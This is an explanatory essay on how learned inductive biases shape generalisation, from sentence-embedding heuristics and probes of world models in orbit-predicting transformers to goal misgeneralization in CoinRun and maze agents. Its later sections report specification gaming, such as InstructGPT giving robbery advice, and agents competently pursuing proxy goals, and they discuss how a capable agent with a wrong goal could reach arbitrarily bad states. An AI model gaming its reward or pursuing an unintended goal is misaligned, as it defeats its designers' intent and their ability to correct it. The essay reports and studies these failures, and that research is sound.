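*Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) evaluated InferSent, then one of the best systems for representing the meaning of sentences. It was trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers created the 550,000 training pairs by reading image captions and writing a sentence of each kind for each caption. InferSent classified 85% of new pairs correctly, compared with 54% for a model that averaged the words and ignored their order.

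The researchers then built about 44,000 test pairs in which word order mattered. All of them were comparisons. For the first sentence "The nurse is more patient than the clerk", the second sentence would take one of these forms:

| Kind of pair | Follows from the first sentence | Contradicts the first sentence | InferSent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The nurse is more patient than the clerk | The clerk is more patient than the nurse | 50% |
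| More and less | The clerk is less patient than the nurse | The nurse is less patient than the clerk | 50% |
| Not | The clerk is not more patient than the nurse | The nurse is not more patient than the clerk | 45% |

A model that ignores word order can't get more than half of these right, and InferSent did no better. It mostly predicted "follows" when two sentences had the same words, and "contradicts" when they differed by "not" or by the switch from "more" to "less".

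These heuristics worked in the training data. A third of all training pairs were contradictions, but only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs with the most words in common were. Pairs containing words with opposite meanings were contradictions 61% of the time, and pairs containing a negation were contradictions 58% of the time. Crowd workers who needed a contradiction had usually written about something completely different or added a "not".

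The heuristic about opposites failed even within part of the training data. Among pairs that shared most of their words and contained opposites, 29% were contradictions, while in 34% the second sentence followed from the first. Opposites still made a contradiction more likely, but contradictions were so rare among pairs with this much overlap that it still wasn't the most likely label. InferSent's mistake on the "more and less" pairs therefore looks rather like base-rate neglect.

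Next, Dasgupta and colleagues added 40,000 comparisons to the training data and retrained the system from scratch. It now classified more than 99% of new comparisons correctly, and its accuracy on the original task stayed at 85%. The architecture had been able to learn the rule, but little in the original data required it to. When the researchers instead trained the already trained system further on comparisons alone, it learned them just as well, but its accuracy on the original task fell to 56%.

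The new comparisons used the same sentence patterns as the added training data, so the result doesn't show that the system had learned to use word order in general. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) are more cautious in a longer account of the work, *Analyzing machine-learned representations*. They report that such systems can apply abstract rules in new contexts under some circumstances, but they also found failures similar to belief bias in people, where the content of an argument interferes with judging its logic.

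### Learning from realistic problems

Learned biases can also help a model. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) tried to give a network the assumptions that suit everyday problems. There were too few real data sets to train on, so they used Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, to generate some. Claude named some features and two categories, such as the sodium, fat and protein in a food and whether it is healthy, then generated examples with numerical values for those features. The researchers collected about 10,000 problems this way.

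The researchers used these problems for meta-learning, in which a network learns how to learn. The network saw a problem's examples one at a time and predicted each one's category from the examples before it. Over 500,000 rounds of training, its parameters came to reflect what the problems had in common. After the researchers froze the parameters, the network could learn a new problem from the examples in its input alone.

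The invented problems resembled 28 real data sets in several ways. A standard linear method reached about 75% accuracy on both, but nearly 100% on the artificial problems researchers often use. In both the real and the invented problems, features were often correlated, and a few of them provided most of the predictive power.

The network was then compared with people on a classic test from 1961, which asks people to sort eight shapes by rules of increasing difficulty. Its error rates followed the human pattern much more closely than those of the same kind of network trained on artificial linear problems. Of eight models, it best explained the choices of the largest share of participants, an estimated 43%, compared with 41% for an older Bayesian model. Claude 2 fitted the human data less well than the network trained on its problems.

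The network also did well on 23 real classification problems, with 30 training examples for each. Its average accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 70.5% for TabPFN, a network 64 times as large, but that difference is within the margin of error. The comparison with two networks of the same size is more informative, because the three differed only in their training problems. The network trained on Claude's problems beat the one trained on problems from random neural networks by 3.5% and the one trained on linear problems by 10%.

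*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 15 experiments, including some on predicting one number from another. About 75% of the relations Claude invented for these experiments were straight lines, mostly rising and passing close to zero. Like people, networks trained on these relations learned rising lines more accurately than falling ones and gave answers that were too low when extrapolating a line beyond the examples.

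In other experiments, the task was to choose the better of two options, which is the kind of problem that take-the-best and tallying solve. When Claude's problems had features ranked by importance, the trained network relied mostly on one feature. When all the features pointed in a known direction, it weighted them almost equally. With neither restriction, its weights fell between these extremes. People switch strategies in the same way, depending on what they know about the features. A network can therefore learn these heuristics from suitable problems, without anyone designing them by hand. The problems don't have to be realistic, because networks trained on artificial problems with the same restrictions learned the same strategies.

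This approach may be somewhat circular, because Claude learned from text that people wrote. The problems it generated may reflect what people believe about the world as well as what is true of it, so a network trained on them could match human judgements because it had picked up human beliefs. The generated problems resemble real data sets, which makes this less of a worry but doesn't rule it out. Jagadish and colleagues also noticed in 2024 that the generated data were centred on the United States and the West, and that their network learned much faster than people do.

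### A probe for learned biases

Claude's problems came from known prompts, so the researchers could inspect the assumptions those prompts encouraged. Usually, developers have a trained model and want to know what it has absorbed. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an inductive bias probe for this. The probe tests whether a model that has learned to predict sequences generalises as if it had also learned the "world model" behind them, which is a set of possible states and a rule that determines which state each input leads to.

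MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* illustrates the simplest test with a frog on a row of lily pads, which calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. The state is the pad it is on. If the frog starts on the first pad, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both take it to the second. The probe works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the next call in many sequences.
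2. Give every pad a random label, 0 or 1, and choose 100 sequences as examples, each with the label of the pad where it ends.
3. Train a copy of the model on these examples, then let it label new sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original model each time.
5. Compare the labels that the copies gave to pairs of sequences.

The probe doesn't measure accuracy, because a small data set can leave several reasonable answers open. It measures which inputs the model treats alike. Let φ(x) be the true state for input x, and let m_D(x) be the model's prediction after training on data set D. The two measures are

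respecting states = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing states = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

A model that tracks the frog's position will give both sequences above the same label every time, and so respects states. A model that only counts how often the frog calls "right" will often label them differently. The second measure is necessary because a model could respect states perfectly by labelling everything 0. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0.

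### Frogs and board games

They tested several types of network on rows of two to five pads, and on the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces. All the networks were excellent at their original task. On five pads, their preferred next call was always a legal one, and in Othello their preferred move was legal more than 99% of the time. The probe gave less impressive results:

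| Network | Five pads: respecting | Five pads: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, an older recurrent design | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, a newer recurrent-style design | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without the original training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Scores were high for very short rows and fell as the number of pads grew. Transformers, the design behind most language models, did worst on the pads.

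In Othello, the networks seem to have grouped boards by which moves were legal. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and the transformer was worse at distinguishing such boards (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed the right set of moves. Training had only required predicting the next move, and the networks had kept about as much information about the board as that task needed.

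A model with a low score may still have learned something useful. Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on new questions, such as whether black or white had more pieces, and networks with better probe scores tended to do better on these. But on that question, the transformer with the original training got 96% right and the one without it got 75%, although their probe scores didn't favor the first. The scores also depend on the number of examples. With 500 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's score for distinguishing Othello boards rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but its score for respecting them fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

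### Good orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

The best-known test by Vafa and colleagues concerns planets. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. The researchers tested whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, had also learned Newton's law.

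Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. The model's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that predicts each planet will stay where it is.

The researchers then applied a version of the probe designed for numerical answers. In Newton's theory, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers trained copies of the model on 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of this state, and compared the copies with a learner that received the state directly. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

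They also tested it on gravity itself. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Copies of the model learned from examples of the true force and then predicted it elsewhere. In our own solar system, with 1% of the forces as examples, the predicted forces were poor. The researchers then had a program search for the formula that best described the predictions for other solar systems. Five samples gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even depend on distance. When a simple learner received the true state, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

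The strange formulas shouldn't be taken literally. A search for formulas always returns one, and a cosine of a cosine may only mean that the predictions followed no simple law. One could also object that the test was unfair, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so its positions don't reveal how strong the force on it is. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two known forces from every test system among the examples. They also repeated the test with pairs of bodies of similar mass and still got a wrong formula. The planet's unknown mass also can't explain the errors in direction, because the force on a planet points towards its sun whatever the planet's mass.

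### Changes that brought Newton's law back

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a transformer to represent gravitational force by changing three things about the training set-up.

The first problem was that the original model received positions as separate symbols. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more related than distant ones, so the model had to learn the layout of space from data, and it did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from its internal representation of the bins, they could explain about 86% of the variation. That makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force. In simpler experiments with waves, they found that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to learn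 an equally good map.

The researchers therefore gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up as the model predicted from its own predictions, and its planets crashed into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the model much more robust. With both changes, it predicted orbits better than the version with bins, but it still hadn't learned Newton's law of gravity. Its internal activity encoded the shape of each ellipse, which Kepler used to describe orbits, almost perfectly, but it encoded the force less well.

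The third change was to let the model see only the last two positions instead of 100. For short time steps Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so the model has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. When the researchers estimated the force from the model's activity, their estimates now explained 99.9% of the force's variation, up from about 90%.

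The model given 100 positions still made better long-range forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So training for accurate forecasts does not favor Newton's approach when the model is given enough past positions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Newtonian model would perform better in situations unlike its training, but this is speculation.

They also made the problem easier by giving the sun's pull the same strength in every simulated system, so the model never had to infer a mass. And they showed only that the force can be read off the model's activity, which doesn't prove that the model would use it to learn a new task. Vafa and colleagues designed their probe partly because of this gap. Finally, limiting the model to two positions gave it a hint based on already knowing the answer. An earlier network also recovered the law of gravity, but its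 designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and the original training task and added physical knowledge in other ways. They trained some models to also predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This reduced the average squared error of the models' forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14, though results varied a lot between training runs. Other models received positions relative to the star and had to predict how their internal representation of a planet would change as the planet moved.

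These last models were the best at learning forces from 25 examples per orbit. The researchers scored each prediction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match perfectly. These models averaged 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain model. That is equivalent to being off by about 57 degrees every time instead of 70. The result is still far from Newton's law, and it comes from a single pretraining run. A different model made the most accurate forecasts under ordinary conditions, which is further evidence that forecasting well and learning the law are separate achievements.

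### Language models and unfamiliar cases

Language models learn from their training text which sequences of words are probable. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable, although the decoding steps are the same. A year later, they found that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, did much better but was still more accurate with probable text. Both models are now several generations old.

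Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 a small version of the planet test. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it at the others. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Within one solar system the masses don't change, so the force is a constant divided by the square of the planet's distance from the sun, and one known value is enough to work out the constant. The training text of all three models certainly included this law. But most of their predictions for the five solar systems were poor, and the formulas that best described them were wrong, though simpler than those for the transformer trained on orbits. The models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, but they didn't apply it to this problem.

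An agent that can run its own experiments has a better chance of noticing which law applies. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests language-model agents in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. In one world, gravity weakens in proportion to distance instead of distance squared, and a constant force pushes everything north. In one recorded run, the agent measured how probes accelerated and correctly inferred the unfamiliar gravity law instead of assuming the textbook one. But it missed the northward force, and its explanation scored four out of ten.

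## When does a mismatch produce a wrong goal instead of a mistake?

When Google Flu Trends overestimated the flu or InferSent misread a comparison, the result was a wrong answer. A system trained to act may instead handle a new situation skilfully but pursue a goal its designers never wanted. Researchers first demonstrated this in simple video games, where they could control how the new situations differed from those in training.

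### Three ways to miss a coin

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Researchers use the game to study reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose the designers want an agent that collects coins, but it finishes a new level without collecting one.

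If the obstacles are unlike those in training, an agent may lose its competence and fall into lava or get stuck. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this capability misgeneralization.

The designers may also have chosen a bad reward. If they rewarded progress to the right because they assumed the coin would be there, an agent that runs past the coin still earns the full reward. This is specification gaming, in which a system exploits a poorly chosen reward.

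In one example of goal misgeneralization, the reward was correct because the agent received it only for touching a coin. But in every training level, running to the right also led to the coin, so training rewarded running right as much as seeking the coin.

| Failure | Is the agent skilful in the new level? | How does the training reward score its behaviour there? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of competence | No | Low |
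| Specification gaming | Yes | High |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes | Low |

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization can look identical, but they need different remedies. A better reward would fix specification gaming but not goal misgeneralization, where the training levels were at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both problems if its designers specify the goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly from it.

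Outside games, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from specification gaming. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, learned from people's ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it would give detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. But the raters' instructions were to put helpfulness first. When other researchers asked, InstructGPT's developers guessed that some raters would have given such answers high marks and others low ones. *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposes asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the robbery advice is goal misgeneralization, and otherwise it is specification gaming. The test is clear in principle, but nobody collected the ratings it requires.

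### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. The levels varied too much for the agent to succeed by memorising a route, but the coin was always beside the wall at the right end. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

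An agent on its way to the end will often touch the coin by accident, so a simple count of coins can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up with the same amount of training, the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have had this small lead only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues similarly calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have weakly influenced it.

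The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. The result at 2% is striking because an agent that ignores the coin loses so little reward. If it still touches the coin in about 55% of the altered levels, it loses the reward in the other 45%, or only 0.9% of all levels.

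"Go to the end" could mean moving right or reaching the wall, and the original training levels didn't separate the two, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. The agent was also trained with a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. The part of the network that chose actions had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

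An agent can learn a proxy goal that doesn't perfectly match the intended one in training. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which appeared in a corner of the screen.

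According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training situations varied enough to produce skills that work elsewhere, and a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but not later. Without enough variety, an agent tends to memorise sequences of actions and fails in new situations. In CoinRun, varied levels made agents competent enough to pursue a wrong goal, but the coin's position, the one thing that could have corrected the goal, never varied. These conditions make a wrong goal possible but not certain, because the agent's inductive biases also affect which goal it learns.

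### Following the wrong partner

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an unplanned example from earlier DeepMind work on cultural transmission. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and during training an expert partner visited them in that order. The agent learned that following the partner earned rewards. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it just as competently and was penalised repeatedly.

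The agent could observe these penalties, but its behaviour didn't change. Following the partner had worked during training, so training did little to teach the agent what to do when following led to penalties. The full paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), contrasts this with a test in which the agent lost its competence after the researchers flipped its view of its surroundings. The same trained network can therefore pursue a wrong goal competently or lose its competence, depending on what changes.

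Shah and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gopher, a DeepMind language model. They asked it to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the values of x and y. Its prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknowns. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a pointless question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. The ten examples fit both a rule of asking only for missing values and a rule of always asking at least one question.

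Even a system that keeps learning after deployment may not recover from such errors. The LessWrong discussion describes an agent that learned continually in a small simulated world where it earned rewards by chopping trees. It learned to chop as fast as possible and wiped out the trees, although it would have earned more by letting them regrow. The trees eventually came back, and the agent learned to do better. If the simulation had been slightly different, so that extinct trees never returned, the agent could not have recovered.

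### Is it a goal or only a shortcut?

A commenter in the same discussion objected that these are failures of capability, since a system that has no way to adapt will fail when its environment suddenly changes. The commenter also found it awkward to speak of a language model's goals at all. On this view, a "goal" is just a shortcut. Image classifiers also rely on features that stop working, and nobody needs to say that a classifier has the goal of finding digits to explain why it fails.

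Both founding papers define goals by behaviour, so "goal" here doesn't imply conscious desires. *Goal Misgeneralization* requires that a system remain capable in the new situation and that its behaviour be consistent with some goal other than the intended one. The system doesn't have to represent that goal internally.

Langosco and colleagues give a formal version. They compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. One treats it as the path of an "agent" pursuing some reward function R, and the other as the path of a "device" that follows a fixed rule d:

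p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible rewards

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible rules

Here η is the prior for each reward or rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is, on average, larger than p_dev(τ), which means that a goal explains the agent's movements better than a fixed rule does.

The researchers tested this definition on a 20 × 20 grid. For paths that went efficiently to the goal's old location, the goal explanation was millions of times as probable as the device explanation. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the device explanation was more probable, and the probability of a goal was only about 7%. The definition can therefore separate clear cases, but these paths came from rules the researchers wrote to imitate each kind of failure. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical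 in larger environments, so nobody has precisely measured whether the CoinRun agent had a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger, and its path fits all three. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular model fits the system. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, but this is only weak evidence that networks don't encode goals, since a better method might have found the difference. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the view that talk of goals can still be useful in practice if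 researchers state their assumptions.

A wrong description of the goal can lead to wrong predictions. In another of the original experiments, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it preferred colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why. Most agents in their first group of 100 also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But many of the same agents preferred the line when it was green.

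The agents received each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the agents had learned to detect the target through a particular channel. The choice of channel was arbitrary and could change when the researchers retrained an agent with a different random seed, which sets its initial weights and its training levels. "Seeks yellow things" was therefore a poor description of the goal. The agents were still competent. A trained agent generally reached an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. The objection is right that the supposed goal was a shortcut in perception, but the agents used their navigation skills to follow it.

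In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside the network of an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them, predictions based on three distances, such as how far away the cheese was, were right 82.4% of the time. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time.

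Mini and colleagues then found 11 channels, out of 128 at one point in the network, that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's preferred move changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network often sent the agent to a location the researchers had chosen, although this didn't work for every location.

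This means that part of the network worked like a target, and that the researchers could change the target while leaving the agent's ability to solve mazes intact. A shortcut in an image classifier doesn't usually come with a separate skill like this. But the evidence doesn't support a single, stable goal. The agent's target depended on the maze, and the channels the researchers found tracked the cheese, which was the intended goal, not the corner.

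Requiring such evidence before using the word "goal" would be too strict. The word is useful if it leads us to predict behavior that "shortcut" would not, such as an agent getting past unfamiliar obstacles on the way to the same wrong place.

### Consistent and erratic failures

A system that pursues a wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to study language models. It divides a model's error into squared bias and variance, as in the analysis of take-the-best, but compares repeated attempts by one trained model instead of models trained on different samples. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

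Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science, programming and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

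*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper confuses this technical meaning of incoherence with the ordinary one. The measure is a share of total error, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable overall. Consistent errors also don't have to come from a goal, since a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it every time. The paper's tasks did not separate an intended goal from a proxy, as moving the coin did. Hägele and colleagues themselves expect bias to dominate when developers train a capable model on a badly specified objective.

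### How far the analogy with heuristics goes

The CoinRun agent is much like a person using a good heuristic. In training, the right end of the level was a 100% valid cue to the coin's location. Moving right was simple, ignored information the agent didn't need, and suited that environment perfectly. Langosco and colleagues cite a 2010 finding that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy, which resembles a less-is-more effect for goals.

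The analogy weakens once the environment changes. People who use take-the-best to compare cities want to pick the larger one, so they and their critics agree on what counts as a correct answer. They can drop the rule when they learn that it has stopped working. The agent that followed its partner did not have the goal of getting the order of the spheres right, and it was still succeeding at following the partner.

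More skill can then make the result worse. Suppose an agent follows its partner to the next sphere with probability p and otherwise picks a sphere at random. A correct sphere scores +1, a wrong one scores −1, and random choices average zero. The agent therefore averages p points per sphere with the expert and −p with the anti-expert. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises its average from 0.5 to 0.9 in training, where it follows the expert, but lowers it from −0.5 to −0.9 with the anti-expert. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes the same problem in agents that plan ahead. A better model of the world normally reduces failures, but if the agent's estimate of what is rewarding is biased, better planning makes it pursue the wrong goal more efficiently.

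Heuristics can have this problem too. If a cue is right only 40% of the time, someone who always follows it does worse than someone who guesses. But a wrong inference about two cities produces one wrong answer, whereas an agent's actions change the situations it faces next, as in the example of the extinct trees. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

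Accidents can still do more harm than wrong goals. The explanatory video channel Rational Animations gives the example of self-driving cars suddenly launched in cities on other continents, where incompetence could kill people. The CoinRun agent had a wrong goal but only missed some coins. The harm a wrong goal does depends on what the system can affect.

### The comparison with evolution

People often explain goal misgeneralization by comparing it to human evolution. In Rational Animations' version, early humans who sought out sweet berries and fatty meat got more energy, which helped them have more surviving children, and sex also led to children. People today still crave sugar and fat where food is plentiful, and they have sex using contraception. Natural selection favoured reproductive success, but it produced people who pursue things that used to be correlated with it.

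As with the coin, the proxies were valid cues in the old environment. Sweetness, for example, was a good sign of useful calories when food was scarce. But the two examples illustrate different failures, and contraception is the closer match to goal misgeneralization. Many people who eat too much ice cream want to be healthy, so their taste misleads them by their own standard, much as a heuristic does in the wrong environment. People who use contraception are usually getting what they want. Their behaviour is a failure only by the standard of reproduction, and human ingenuity has widened the gap between sex and reproduction by inventing contraceptives.

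Critics say the comparison describes evolution loosely. Natural selection has no fixed objective, because the traits that help an organism reproduce depend on its surroundings and on other organisms. Defenders accept this but reply that reinforcement learning can have changing targets too, especially when several agents learn together.

Evolution also had no designer who intended anything, and it could not inspect and correct a behaviour the way the researchers did when they moved the coin in 2% of levels. People were also not trained in one environment and then released, unchanged, into another. Everyone alive today has learned from childhood in the modern world, so their behaviour reflects both inherited drives and recent experience.

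Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against a related claim that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did. This dispute is about capabilities, so it doesn't settle whether goals carry over to new environments. Some critics go further and treat human evolution as weak evidence that goals do carry over.

Evolution is a single case that nobody can rerun with one condition changed. It suggests that selecting for one outcome can produce capable creatures that pursue another, but we can't use it to estimate how often training will do the same. The CoinRun experiments are better evidence that this can happen in AI, because they used an actual training method and the researchers could test the effect of moving the coin.

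## Which goal does an agent learn when several fit its training?

When training rewards two goals equally, such as seeking the coin and running right in CoinRun, the agent's inductive biases determine which one it learns. A researcher who knew those biases well enough could predict the goal before deployment, and experiments in small mazes have partly achieved this for very simple agents. For advanced AI systems, people have mostly argued from which goals are simplest or most numerous, and they disagree about whether such arguments are any evidence of what a system will learn.

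### One object, several possible goals

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained convolutional networks to find an object in mazes of 8 × 8 squares. The object was a red, blue or black cross, plus, diamond or ring, giving 12 possible goals. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step. If the object was always a red cross, an agent could do equally well by seeking red things, crosses, or only red crosses. Colour and shape were both perfectly valid cues, so validity couldn't determine which one the agent would use.

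The researchers first trained 12 agents, one for each goal. They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, one for each red or black object, which gave 96 two-stage agents. The main analysis covers these 108 agents. For a later part of the study, they trained another 190 agents, adding mazes that contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. This brought the total to 298.

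To find out what the agents had learned to pursue, Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced every pair 100 times.

An agent that has only seen one object at a time has not been trained to choose between two. Its choices might have been erratic, or circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. To check, the researchers scored each object for each agent using the Elo system, which ranks chess players. The system assumes that odds multiply. If an agent chooses a red cross over a blue ring 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. If it also chooses the blue ring over a green plus 80% of the time, it should choose the red cross over the green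 plus with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time.

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's object pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This figure covers all the agents but excludes near-ties, where the rates at which an agent chose the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, but this finding about their behaviour doesn't show that the networks represented a goal internally.

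### Shape, colour and earlier goals

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. But the result depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross preferred other crosses to other red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a slight preference for diamonds.

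In the earlier maze experiments with a yellow line, most agents had chosen by colour instead. Part of the reason may be that the images were shrunk before they reached the network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this made line-shaped objects invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. Agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line after the researchers fixed this, so it can't be the whole explanation. Still, the rule that convolutional networks prefer shape is too broad to predict an agent's goal, which depends on how easily the network can detect each feature in the images it receives.

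One of Brown and Young's agents learned to reach a blue diamond in its first stage of training and a cross in its second. Afterwards it valued crosses, but it still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Agents whose goals had covered more features also pursued more kinds of object.

An agent's existing preferences could also stop it from learning something new. Another agent learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross. Its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. An agent that already pursues red objects can reach a red cross without noticing its shape. In some cases like this, the agent's reward didn't dip when the goal changed, so further training had little to correct.

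The order of the stages therefore mattered when the two goals shared a feature. Crosses often ended up with a much lower value when they came second than first. When the goals shared no features, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters:

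1. Start with ten latent values, w, one for each colour and shape, all set to the same number.
2. Calculate the value of an object as v = φ · Sw. Here φ lists the object's features as ones and zeros, and S is a table of numbers, the saliency matrix, that describes how easily the network learns each feature.
3. Turn values into choices. The probability of reaching object a when b is also present is exp(vₐ)/(exp(vₐ) + exp(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
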